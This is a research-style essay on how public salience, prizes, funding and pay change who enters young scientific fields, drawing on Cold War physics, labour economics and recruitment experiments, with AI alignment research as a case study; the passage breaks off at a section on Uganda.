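# How public attention changes who enters a young research field, and why: evidence from the history of science and the growth of AI alignment research

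## What a young research field is and what attention can do to it

When a small research field becomes famous, more people join it, and they may differ from the earlier members in their goals, training and ways of thinking. Historians and sociologists of science have studied this change in several cases, including American physics during the Cold War and the rush into COVID-19 research. AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, has been going through the same change in the 2020s. A subject's *public salience* is the amount of attention it gets from people who don't work on it. The effect of a jump in salience depends a good deal on the state of the field when it happens.

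### What makes a field, and what makes it young

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, treat a field as any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study one subject. The community is cohesive because its members work on shared problems, read one another's work, have places to publish, and, in some cases, earn a living from the research. People may share problems and read one another's work for decades before anyone founds a journal or advertises a post. For questions about entry, a field is young while it has few journals, degrees and posts, however many years it has existed.

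Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundary affects what researchers feel obliged to read, whom they work with, how they evaluate results and whom outsiders treat as experts. These effects strengthen once journals, funders and departments adopt the same boundary. In a young field, little of this is settled, so people can join without a particular degree. That helps recruitment, and a large enough group of newcomers can change what the field is about.

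The effect of newcomers also depends on the size of the field. If a field of 100 people grows to 300 in two years and nobody leaves, two-thirds of its members have less than two years' experience in it. If the same 200 people joined a field of 10,000, they would make up only about 2% of it.

### Three accounts of how fields form

In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price reported that the numbers of scientists and papers had both doubled every ten to fifteen years since Newton's time. His explanation was that existing papers lead to new ones. The average paper was cited about once a year, and a new paper cited about twelve others, so every twelve existing papers led to one more each year, a growth rate of roughly 8%. Such growth eventually reaches a ceiling set by the supply of people or money, which gives an S-shaped curve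 with a slow start, a steep climb and a plateau. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of authors, r the early growth rate and K the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small, because the term in brackets is close to 1, and it slows to zero as N approaches K.

The S-curve is hard to confirm. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, whose objection Chubin (1985) discusses in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, thought that straight lines or plain exponentials fitted most of the published graphs just as well. Chubin adds that the shape of any such curve depends on which publications the analyst includes. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found a different shape in American physics after the Second World War, where the yearly number of new PhDs rose exponentially and then fell just as steeply, with no plateau.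 A field that has just become famous could be on either curve, and nobody can tell which while the numbers are still rising.

Price also noticed that authors at the research front cite one another in clusters of about a hundred. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, he called these groups "invisible colleges", a phrase he took from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, and he thought personal relationships limited how large they could grow. The sociologist Diana Crane combined publication records with questionnaires for 102 mathematicians and 221 rural sociologists to learn whether the people in these clusters knew one another. Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) records her definition of an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a ...". A few people in each area did much of the recruiting. In an early test, Crane found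 that a tie to at least one highly productive scientist brought less productive ones into a large network of influence. Her respondents also named people who had never published in the area as often as people who had, so the groups were open to outsiders even then.

Crane's model offers a mechanism for Price's curve. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* describes a research area in which the most widely used new ideas spread by personal influence from one adopter to the next, and in which both the supply of ideas and the willingness to accept them fell in the last decade. That pattern would produce an S-shaped curve. The evidence was thin, and Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, called her model "highly speculative", though she believed later studies had mostly supported it. Harvey objects that it doesn't explain why invisible colleges form.

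Even so, the model suggests why fame might disrupt a field. Newcomers to an invisible college come in through an insider, who meets them, forms a view of them and teaches them how things are done. People who learn of a field from a newspaper have had no such contact. If there are many of them, the insiders cannot make up for it afterwards, because a network that depends on personal acquaintance can handle only perhaps a hundred people.

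Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, also sociologists, started from conflict. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), Frickel and Gross compared new fields and schools of thought to social movements: collective efforts to pursue a research programme that others in the scholarly world resist. They offered four propositions:

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the dominant ideas of the day.
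- It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
- It does better the more places it has (laboratories, conferences, retreats, departments) where members can meet possible recruits.
- Its success depends on members framing their ideas so that they resonate with what people in the neighbouring fields already care about.

Frickel told Muehlhauser in the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) that new ideas are necessary, but the ones that succeed have champions who organise. He also conceded that the case studies behind this kind of theory do not generalise well by themselves. The commentary *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) criticises Frickel and Gross for listing favourable conditions with little detail on how they operate in any particular case. Nobody could use the theory to forecast how many people will join a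 field.

The definition helps explain why sudden fame can matter so much. A movement normally takes years to assemble prestigious allies, money and recruits, but fame can bring all of them at about the same time. However, the definition also assumes that others resist the programme. Someone who joins despite that resistance gives something up, perhaps reputation or career prospects. Once the field is celebrated, new members give up less or nothing, so an observer can infer less from their joining about how much they care.

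### Epistemic culture

Newcomers bring habits as well as motives. An *epistemic culture* is a community's shared habits for choosing questions, judging evidence and deciding whom to believe. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who observed physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and compared them with molecular biologists.

Knorr Cetina's clearest contrast in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* is between how physicists and molecular biologists respond when an experiment goes wrong. Physicists stop and study the fault until they can show, with data, where it came from. They spend more of an experiment's time designing, installing and understanding their own equipment than on the data. When a reaction fails, molecular biologists usually try several variations of the procedure and keep whichever one works, rather than investigate the cause.

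Physicists and molecular biologists also handle disagreement differently. In early 1991 physicists had about 45 competing sets of functions describing how the constituents of a proton are distributed, and no way to tell which was right. They preferred to analyze a measurement with every set and report the spread in the results as part of the error. In molecular biology, rival theories lead to arguments and opposing camps, and no one would think to compute an error bar from them.

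Neither habit is sloppy. If a biologist's vector (a virus or plasmid that carries DNA into a cell) produces the wrong protein, no calculation can remove the mistake, so somebody has to rebuild the vector. Knorr Cetina argues that such habits depend on one another, so importing one from another science would mean changing many others. Much of the biologists' skill is also unwritten, and they prefer to learn a technique by visiting a laboratory where it works rather than from a protocol. A field whose know-how spreads that way can absorb only as many newcomers as its experienced members can train in person. If it grows faster, many of its people will still be working by the habits of the fields they came from.

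### What attention carries

"Attention" is a loose word for at least four things that can reach a possible recruit.

*News* is the information that the field exists. It should bring in people who would have come earlier had they heard of the field. Many of these will be *committed entrants*, people who would want to work on the problem even if it brought no fame or extra pay.

*Status* is the respect people get for working on the subject. It matters to those who care how colleagues see them, including established scientists who were already interested but did not want to look foolish.

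*Money and jobs* attract people who compare offers and have skills they could use in other fields. They also let committed people enter who could not otherwise afford to, so we cannot assume that everyone who joins when pay rises is a careerist.

*Urgency* is the sense that the problem must be solved soon. It probably attracts people who would otherwise find the subject dull, and some of them will likely leave when the problem seems less pressing.

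Publicity, funding, jobs and prestige usually arrive together. A frightening news story draws attention to a subject, politicians respond with grants, universities advertise posts, and the topic becomes respectable. If applications then triple, the total doesn't show which of the four caused the increase, yet the right remedy depends on the cause. A funder who believes that good people have never heard of the field should pay for publicity and introductory courses. If good people know about the field but cannot afford to join it, the funder should pay for salaries, because publicity would mostly add applicants for posts that do not exist.

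Research on prizes can partly separate the effect of attention from other causes of growth, such as funding. In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) matched each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown similarly for ten years before the award. After the award, the prizewinning topics drew more new authors than their matches. For 2,853 of the topics, the researchers could also trace grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The extra growth appeared even though the level of those grants was the same before and after the prize.

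So a topic can attract people without a funding boom. The comparison does not separate the effect of status from that of news, since a prize spreads both. Jin and colleagues report associations and do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. Topics grew faster when the prize came with money, although paying one laureate is very different from funding a hundred new jobs.

### Who counts as a newcomer

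An *entrant* is a person who starts doing research in a field, whatever they did before. A *rookie* is an entrant whose first research publication is in the field, such as a doctoral student whose first published paper tests whether a chatbot misleads its users. A *switcher* is an entrant who already had a research record elsewhere, such as a cryptographer who starts publishing on misleading chatbots after ten years of papers on encryption.

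A *relabeller* keeps doing much the same work but adopts the name of the popular field. An example is a researcher who has long studied adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail, and now describes that work as AI safety. The new description may be fair, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini include robustness in AI safety. They also report that there is no consensus on what belongs in the field, which makes relabelling easy to do and hard to detect. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted about 69,000 conference papers by subject and classed robustness work on narrow or already deployed models separately from safety. Whether the robustness researcher counts as a new entrant therefore depends on which classification is used.

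Counts of "new researchers" vary widely depending on how "new" is defined. Jin and colleagues count anyone who publishes on a topic for the first time as an entrant. Only 46.3% of the entrants to prizewinning topics were rookies, so an analyst who counted only people new to research would exclude more than half of these entrants.

The count changes even more if it includes only people who have written more than one paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a combined set of AI safety and AI ethics papers, in which only 4,564 authors, or 22%, contributed to more than one paper. That implies about 20,700 authors in all. Counting jobs produces a different figure. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* adds up the staff of known organisations and estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety for 2025, though one reader objected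 that it had missed dozens of organisations.

Authors who publish only one paper are common in science. Price observed that most people who publish once or twice never publish again, and he put the yearly "birth rate" of authors at perhaps 17% and the "death rate" at 10%. At those rates a field of 100 authors gains 17 in a year and loses 10, so counting arrivals gives more than twice the growth that counting members does. Arrivals are the right group for studying motives, but the people who stay, and whoever taught them, matter more for studying how a field's habits change.

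### AI alignment research as a case

AI alignment research asks how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems whose abilities exceed those of the people supervising them. In one proposed method, two AI systems debate an answer so that a person who could not have checked it alone can judge who won. The field began with a small community of writers, philosophers and institutes who started worrying in the early 2000s about machines more intelligent than people. One of those institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the 2014 interview with Frickel about how intellectual movements succeed. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of the wider category, AI safety, to the mid-2010s, with alignment as its first focus, and most counts still include alignment in that category. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety's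 share of accepted papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The field became famous so quickly that researchers can still interview many of the people who knew it when it was tiny. News, status, money and urgency all reached it within a few years, which also makes the case hard to interpret. AI systems became far more capable over the same period, so a person who joined in 2024 may have been responding to the field's fame or to the systems themselves.

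## How attention brings in more researchers, and why the inflow overshoots

In alignment research, as in some other fields, fame and real changes in the subject are hard to separate. Prizes partly solve this problem, because a topic becomes more prominent on a known date, set by a committee's decision.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

Jin and colleagues gathered data on 405 prizes, including the Turing Award in computing and hundreds of lesser-known awards, which were awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Because a prize usually goes to a person and not a topic, the team counted every topic on which the winner had already published at least ten papers. This threshold agreed with Wikipedia's lists of what scientists are known for, but it is generous and could include topics that the committee never considered. It produced about 12,000 prizewinning topics, and the team found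 suitable matches for 11,539 of them, in 19 disciplines.

Jin and colleagues matched topics on six yearly measures: papers, citations, the citations of the topic's leading authors, continuing authors, new authors, and "stars", the most-cited 5% of scientists in the whole discipline. For each prizewinning topic, they first picked up to 40 candidates from the same discipline and ranked them by the average squared gap between the candidate's and the prizewinning topic's logarithms on the six measures, over the prize year and the ten years before it. Using logarithms compares topics proportionally, so 10 authors against 20 is as large a gap as 100 against 200. An optimisation procedure then chose five matches for each topic so that the prizewinners and the matches, as groups, did not differ significantly in any of 66 comparisons, one for each measure in each of the eleven years.

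Prizewinning topics and their matches began to diverge the year after the prize. Ten years after it, the prizewinning topics were attracting 37% more new authors a year than the average for their matches (a log difference of 0.313). They also had 40% more papers, 47% more stars and 55% more continuing authors. About 46% of a typical prizewinning topic's new authors that year were rookies.

Most of the growth would probably have happened without the prize. The regression estimates show that prizewinning topics had about 2.6 times as many new authors a year in the decade after the prize date as in the decade before, compared with about 2.1 times for the matched topics. Only about 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches, when about half would be expected to by chance.

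Only 76% of the matched topics had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which left a possible gap in the evidence that NIH grants did not drive the extra growth. Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison using only matches with NIH grants and got the same result. They acknowledge that other funders may behave differently. The comparison also doesn't test whether universities respond to a prize by hiring in the area.

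Jin and colleagues have good reason not to make a causal claim. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Economists often use it to estimate causes, but that requires assuming that the two groups would have kept growing in parallel without the prizes. Ten years of parallel growth makes that assumption more believable, though committees do not choose at random. A good committee may know about a breakthrough that hasn't yet shown up in publication counts, and then the topic would have grown quickly without the prize. In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Brian Uzzi, one of the three researchers, said that prizes have the effect on science that people usually credit to money, which is a stronger claim than the design supports.

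The gap in new authors after ten years was also 13.8% larger when the prize went to research that was more recent by one standard deviation. Uzzi suggests that scientists look for areas with good returns, and take a prize for recent work as a sign that a boom is coming. If the work was done ten years earlier, they would assume that other people have already taken the best opportunities. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if prize committees could foresee which topics were about to grow, because recent work is more likely to be at the start of its rise.

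The astrophysicist Samaya Nissanke told Physics Magazine that more potential students and postdocs had shown interest in joining her group since she won a $100,000 prize in 2020.

There is no sign of a bust in the prize data. The gap was still there after ten years, and existing authors were unusually likely to stay in the prizewinning topics. But ten years is a short time to see what happens when a large group of newcomers all need careers.

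### The boom and bust in American physics

Kaiser tracked American physics over a much longer period. Between 1890 and 1941, the number of physics doctorates American universities awarded each year grew by 5 to 6% annually, doubling about every thirteen years. Doctorates in chemistry and English grew faster. Between 1945 and 1951, the number of physics doctorates grew by about 50% a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

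This first burst had causes other than Sputnik, the Soviet satellite often credited with the expansion of American science, which went up six years later, in October 1957. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, helped bring more than two million of them into colleges and universities, and enrolments rose in nearly every subject. Physics still grew almost twice as fast as chemistry, so the veterans can't be the whole explanation. The atomic bomb had made physicists famous, and for the next quarter of a century the Department of Defense paid for the education of nearly all the country's physics graduate students. Degree counts can't separate the effect of the fame from the effect of the money.

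The next phase began with statistics on Soviet technical education. In the 1950s two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, wrote long reports on the subject for research centres that the CIA secretly funded. DeWitt's tables appeared to show the Soviet Union graduating two to three times as many people a year in science and engineering as the United States. Both men warned readers about such comparisons, and Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side. Soviet degrees did not correspond neatly to American ones, and many Soviet students were taking correspondence courses, in which they posted their homework to overworked instructors and never entered a laboratory.

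The ratio was also wrong for how people used it, as anyone who opened the reports could have seen. It held only for a total that combined engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. Adding science and mathematics and removing agriculture and health shrank the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. In physics, the subject that worried people most, DeWitt's own tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

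Few people seem to have checked the "two to three times" ratio. Before Sputnik, *The New York Times* ran a front-page story in 1954 about Russia overtaking America in training technicians, and officials from the CIA and the Department of Defense repeated the ratio in speeches and in testimony to Congress. After the launch, Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion. Isidor Rabi urged President Eisenhower to use the satellite as a pretext for more scientific training. Hans Bethe, a past president of the American Physical Society, gave the ratio in radio addresses, though his handwritten notes show that he did not know where it came from.

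The National Defense Education Act, which became law in September 1958, released about $1 billion for education in subjects that Congress considered important for defence. In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year, at a time when American universities were producing only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. Kaiser calculates that this immediately raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70%. Universities expanded to match, and the number of American institutions awarding doctorates in physics rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 by 1970. The crowding also changed how physicists taught.

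Then several sources of support for physics weakened at about the same time. Auditors at the Department of Defense questioned what the military was getting for its spending on basic research. Protesters against the Vietnam War targeted physics facilities on campus. The government stopped exempting graduate students from the draft in 1969, and in the early 1970s détente and a weak economy led to cuts in defence and education spending. Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980, while doctorates across all subjects fell by only 8%.

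Physics jobs became scarce before the number of students fell. Until the mid-1960s, more employers than applicants registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service. By 1968 there were nearly four applicants for each advertised job. In 1971, the year of the peak, 1,053 people registered for 53 jobs. Most people who received their doctorates that year would have started graduate school in the mid-1960s, when the service was still short of applicants.

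The bust also reached historians, whose departments had grown along with the universities around them, even though few people had called for more historians to help win the Cold War. At their association's annual meeting in the early 1970s, 2,481 young historians competed for 188 posts, and by 1980 doctorates in history had fallen 39% from their peak.

### Attention without money

Sputnik was news in Britain too, but Kaiser finds no new burst of physicists there, or in Canada or Australia. In the decade after the launch, the yearly number of British physics doctorates doubled at exactly the same rate as British doctorates in all subjects. In Canada, physics doctorates doubled nearly 20% more slowly than doctorates in all subjects. Advanced physics training in Australia did little more than keep up with the population, even though the country started a nuclear power programme in the mid-1950s.

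Physics had grown very rapidly in Britain and Canada immediately after the war, so universities there were capable of expanding. But after 1957 they had nothing like the American fellowships. The comparison suggests that a famous event by itself does little to increase the number of trained researchers.

I would not put much weight on a comparison of three countries, however, because Americans had more reason than Britons or Canadians to see the satellite as a threat. The British may have heard the news without feeling much urgency. American physics had also been outgrowing other subjects for years before the launch. The Soviet Union had the pattern most like America's, and the number of new physicists entering its workforce grew by an average of 10.7% a year between 1951 and 1974. Soviet citizens had no reason to fear their own satellite, so the resemblance probably has more to do with what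 the two governments were funding.

This may be consistent with the prize study, where topics gained people without extra grants, because a scientist who already has a salary and a laboratory can write a paper on a newly fashionable topic without asking anyone for money. A doctoral student needs a supervisor and several years of funding. Attention alone may be enough to move existing researchers between neighbouring topics, but increasing the total number of researchers requires somebody to pay for their training.

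### The cobweb model

Economists' standard explanation for swings like the one in physics is the cobweb model. Students respond to pay, but they take years to train, so they enter the field after the conditions that attracted them have changed. The model is named after the pattern the cycle traces on a graph of wages against the size of the workforce.

As an invented example, suppose that starting pay in a field, in thousands of dollars, is w = 150 − 0.5N, where N is the number of graduates in a cohort. Students look at what current graduates earn, and one student enrols for every $1,000 of that pay. The field is in balance with 100 graduates earning $100,000 each. Now suppose a national scare makes employers willing to pay $30,000 more for any given number of graduates, so that w = 180 − 0.5N.

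| Cohort | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| Graduating during the scare | 100 | $130,000 |
| Second | 130 | $115,000 |
| Third | 115 | $122,500 |
| Fourth | about 123 | about $119,000 |

The new balance is 120 graduates earning $120,000. The second cohort overshoots it because its members all reacted to a $130,000 salary that lasted only while graduates were scarce. The third cohort reacts to the low pay that followed and undershoots. If each extra graduate lowers pay by b and each extra unit of pay attracts c more students, every cohort's distance from the balance is −bc times the previous cohort's. Here bc is 0.5, so the swings halve each time, but they would grow if bc were greater than 1.

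The outcome is worse if the scare ends while the second cohort is still in training. Demand returns to its old level, and the cohort's 130 graduates earn only $85,000 each, less than anyone earned before the scare. Physicists in 1971 were in roughly this position.

The economist Richard Freeman applied the model to new graduates in 1971, with good reason. Engineers were in short supply around 1960, in surplus around 1970, and in short supply again later in the 1970s, according to *The Effect of Superstar Firms on College Major Choice* (Choi, Lou and Mukherjee, 2018).

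The model has failed as a tool for forecasting the labour market for scientists and engineers. Kaiser quotes an expert panel of the National Research Council, which reviewed decades of attempts and concluded that "accurate forecasts have not been produced". Later versions used expected future wages instead of current ones, but this did not solve the problem. One likely reason is that the model takes demand as given and explains only how supply reacts to it. In physics, demand depended on defence budgets and a war, and an economist in 1962 could not have predicted either for 1971.

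### Speculative bubbles

Students in the cobweb model look only at pay, so the model leaves out fame. Kaiser prefers to compare the physics boom to a speculative bubble, which the economist Robert Shiller defines as a situation where investors' enthusiasm, more than any consistent estimate of real value, keeps prices high. Shiller describes a process of hype, amplification and feedback. In Kaiser's account, the hype was the "two to three times" ratio, Sputnik helped physicists and journalists amplify it, and the education act provided the feedback by funding fellowships in response to the alarm.

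In the cobweb model, more entrants push pay down, which discourages the next cohort, whereas in the bubble model, growth attracts attention and leads people to expect more growth, which encourages further growth until something external stops it. In a bubble, a field that is getting crowded can therefore look more promising to outsiders than it did when it was small.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kaiser's best example of hype starts in the mid-1950s, so it can't explain the steepest growth, which was over by 1951. Nobody can show that there were too many physicists at the time without estimating the "real value" of a physicist, which is hard to do. A student who took a fellowship in 1959 made a good decision, since employers still outnumbered applicants when the student finished the degree. And the boom ended because the government changed its priorities, not because people discovered that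 the ratio was false. The bubble model describes well how national policy came to depend on a bad number, but it is no better than the cobweb model at predicting when the fall will come.

It happened again in the 1980s, when military spending under President Reagan and fear of Japanese competition pushed physics enrolments nearly back to their late-1960s peak. From 1986 the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Its projection counted supply but left out demand. Few sceptics spoke up until the Cold War had ended and unemployment among mathematicians and scientists with doctorates had reached double digits. By 2002 the yearly number of physics doctorates was 26% below its 1990s peak, compared with a fall of about 6% across all subjects. Congress held angry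 hearings, and the foundation eventually dismantled the division that had made the projection.

### Students who follow famous firms

Physics had fame, fellowships and defence jobs all at once, so the effect of fame is hard to separate from the others. Choi and colleagues tried to isolate it by studying what American undergraduates do when a few companies in an industry become spectacularly successful. They measured this by the skewness of stock returns within the industry, which is high when a handful of firms do far better than the rest. They controlled for the industry's average return, volatility and past wages, so the remaining variation reflects the presence of star firms more than the industry's general health.

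They measured skewness from three to seven years before graduation, when most students choose a subject. When it was one standard deviation higher, about 10% more students graduated in related subjects. These graduates then earned about 1.1% less in entry-level jobs, and the number of those jobs did not increase. This would be expected if supply had grown but demand had not. If the students had correctly foreseen a growing industry, both pay and jobs should have risen. The result holds after controlling for past wages, so it is distinct from the cobweb, and students were responding to the stars as well as to salaries. Skewness in the last two years before graduation, when it was too late for most students to change subject, had little effect.

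Their neatest test uses the ratings of *Law & Order*, a long-running television drama about police and prosecutors. These ratings contain almost no information about future demand for lawyers. When viewership was one standard deviation higher, 7.5% more people later took the law school entrance test, 4.6% more graduated from law school, and new lawyers' real pay was 2.6% lower. The estimate comes from one profession and one programme, so it could easily reflect some other trend, but it's hard to see how the viewers could have been acting on good career information.

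The effects on pay were small but lasting. In a survey of graduates with an average age of 44, those who had chosen their subject in a high-skewness period earned up to 0.9% less than others and were 4% more likely to work outside their field. The lower pay could also mean that the additional students were less able. The *Online Appendix to Superstar Firms and College Major Choice* compares their family backgrounds with those of other students and finds no systematic difference, but family background is only an indirect measure of ability.

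The appendix also reports that star firms did not increase the total number of science and engineering degrees. Students moved from one technical subject to another, so when a famous field gains students, some other field loses them. This fits the contrast between prizes, where attention moved people between fields, and Sputnik, where money increased the total.

Dong Lou, one of the three economists, gave a simple explanation for the overshoot in LSE's *Superstar firms and below-average wages* (2021). A student sees Facebook succeed and concludes that technology is a good industry to enter, but thousands of others reach the same conclusion in the same year. None of them knows how many others there are until they all apply for jobs. The final version of the study, *Superstar Firms and College Major Choice* (2026), keeps the main findings on enrolment and pay.

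Computer science, which Facebook made glamorous, may now be in the downward part of the cycle. According to Revelio Labs' *What You Study Matters More Than Where You Study* (2026), the first-year pay premium for its graduates has fallen to about $27,000, after more than a decade above $40,000. The same firm's *Computer science has hit its high water mark* reports that students have started to move to subjects with rising premiums, such as finance and mechanical engineering. A glut of graduates would explain the falling premium in computer science, but so would weaker demand from employers who now use AI to write code, and we can't tell which from the pay figures alone.

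### What it costs to move an established scientist

Undergraduates can change direction easily because they have not yet put much work into any one field. Switching is far harder for working scientists. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much harder using data from 2002 to 2009 on the NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for a topic and invite scientists to propose projects on it. The study treated scientists as closer to a topic the more vocabulary their earlier abstracts shared with the request, as the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains.

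Closeness mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity affected a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Larger sums attracted more applicants, but the effect was weak. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which estimated that the agency would have to quadruple the funds to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, at an extra cost of $1 million a year. Myers considered this a small change in substance. The estimate implies that the original funding was roughly $330,000 a year.

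Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than cover the additional cost. A funder might reasonably pay the premium to get a particular problem solved, but should expect to spend a lot to fill a new field with experienced people from distant ones.

This may be consistent with the 47% more stars in prizewinning topics, because a scientist counts as working on a topic after publishing on it, and many of these stars may already have been close to the topic. Publishing one paper in a neighbouring area is a much smaller move than starting a new research programme. If switching is as expensive as Myers estimates, most people who make a lasting move into a newly famous field should be those who were nearby or had not yet specialised.

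The second group arrives late. A student who chooses physics because of this year's headlines will be looking for a job in six or more years. Leaving the field will then be harder than choosing another subject would have been, because other fields value a new specialist's skills less. That helps explain why the graduates in the superstar study were still earning less some twenty years after college.

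## Why newcomers join: how fame and pay change the mix of motives

Many scientists stay in their field because switching is hard. To explain why some move anyway, we also need to know what they expect to gain.

### A simple entry rule

Suppose that a person who has heard of a field joins it if

interest + status + pay > cost of switching.

A person joins a new field when interest, status and pay together outweigh the difficulty of moving. Interest is how much the person values working on the problem itself. Status is negative if their colleagues would think them odd for joining. Pay is the salary in the new field minus what they could earn elsewhere, so it can also be negative. The difficulty of moving includes retraining and lost seniority. For a committed entrant, interest alone outweighs that difficulty.

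In an invented example with yearly amounts, switching fields costs everyone $30,000. Before the field is famous, joining it means losing status worth $5,000 and $10,000 in pay. Once it is famous, joining brings status worth $10,000 and an extra $15,000 in pay.

| Person's interest | Total gain before fame | Total gain after fame |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45: joins, if they have heard of the field | 85: joins |
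| 35 | 20: stays out | 60: joins |
| 10 | −5: stays out | 35: joins |

The person with an interest of 10 comes only for the rewards. The person with an interest of 35 is committed, but stayed out while the field was poor and obscure because joining required too large a sacrifice. If both arrive in the year salaries rise, an observer can't tell them apart.

Fame therefore brings in both people who had not heard of the field and people who come for the rewards. Suppose that 1,000 people would care enough to join, but only 100 of them have heard of the field, and all 100 are in it. Attention then brings in another 500 of them, while status and salaries draw in 300 other people. The committed share falls from 100% to 67%. An early member will meet far more uncommitted colleagues than before and may well conclude that the field is getting worse, even though the number of committed people has risen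 sixfold.

The share of committed members had to fall here because it started at 100%. If the field had started with 100 committed members and 100 who came for the rewards, the same final numbers would mean a rise from 50% to 67%. In general, the share rises when the committed group grows by a larger percentage than the rest. News that comes without much money or prestige should have this effect, as should grants that are large enough for committed people to live on but too small to attract anyone else.

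Later waves of attention will probably dilute a field more than early ones. Once all 1,000 people have heard of the field, none are left to reach, but rising rewards can keep attracting others. If a second wave brought in 300 more committed people and 900 others, only a quarter of that wave would be committed, compared with 62.5% of the first, and the field's committed share would drop to 43%.

The rule and the example each make a simplification that matters. The rule treats people's interest in the work as fixed, so higher pay never makes the work itself less appealing. The example ignores ability, although the people with the most to offer may have to give up the most to join.

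### What scientists give up to do research

If scientists value interesting work, they should accept lower salaries for jobs that let them do more science. Average salaries are a poor test of this, because employers may offer the best candidates both more money and more freedom. A better test is to compare the offers held by a postdoctoral biologist who has several at once. Among such offers, the jobs with more science tended to pay less, even when university jobs were excluded. The pattern depends on comparing offers made to the same person.

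However, a scientist who takes a pay cut may not be a committed entrant. In *A taste for science*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about careers in universities and industry. Their "taste for science" includes a desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, and an interest in basic research. Peer recognition is a form of status, and publications help people get their next job. Many fields offer independence, so a person who loves it need not care about any particular problem. Low pay would keep out people who want money but do little to deter those who want a reputation.

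Motives may also affect the work. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance of Scientists* links survey answers from industrial researchers with doctorates to their patents. The researchers who cared most about intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more novel and influential patents. This is only a correlation, and people may enjoy hard problems more because they are good at solving them.

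Surveys like these cover people who are already in research, so they can't show who would have come if the rewards had been different. Economists have tested this more directly for public-service jobs in Zambia, Uganda and Mexico by changing the rewards and seeing who applied.

### Zambia: advertising a career

In 2010 the Zambian government created a civil service job, community health assistant, to replace informal health workers, many of them volunteers for charities and religious groups. An official wondered whether offering a career ladder would bring in "people with less sense of community", as the economist Oriana Bandiera recalled in the AEA's *Does offering more career advancement attract less motivated workers?*

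Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in 48 districts (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, 2020). In half of the districts, the recruitment posters had the words "boost your career" and listed posts a recruit might be promoted to, such as nurse. In the other half, the posters began "Want to serve your community?" The job and the entry requirements were the same in both.

The team collected data on 1,585 applicants who came to interviews. Applicants in the career districts scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on exams than those elsewhere, and 25% of them hoped to reach a higher post in the health ministry, compared with 19% elsewhere. Their average score for public spirit, which combined a wish to stay in the community with a measure of how closely they identified with it, was lower, at 2.34 against 2.51. But this difference was not statistically significant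 (p = 0.24): chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The result is too weak to support the conclusion that the career poster attracted less public-spirited applicants.

The gap also appeared only among weaker candidates. Applicants with the best exam results were about equally public-spirited in both groups, although this comparison is imprecise too. Local panels mostly chose strong candidates, so the career districts ended up with more capable health workers who seemed to care just as much.

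These workers also made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their districts, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% relative to the other districts. All the recruits had trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, so they now had the same career to look forward to. The difference in performance should therefore come from who took the job.

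Ashraf and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which more able people have better alternatives. In a made-up example, a job pays $60,000 a year, and nobody values helping the community at more than $30,000 a year. Someone who could earn $90,000 elsewhere will apply only if they value helping at the full $30,000. If the pay rises to $80,000, that person needs to value it at only $10,000, so less public-spirited people of the same ability will now apply. But the ablest applicant is now someone who could earn $110,000 elsewhere, and that person must also value helping at the full $30,000. The average applicant may care less than before, but the best applicants are more able and care just as much.

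### Uganda: advertising high pay

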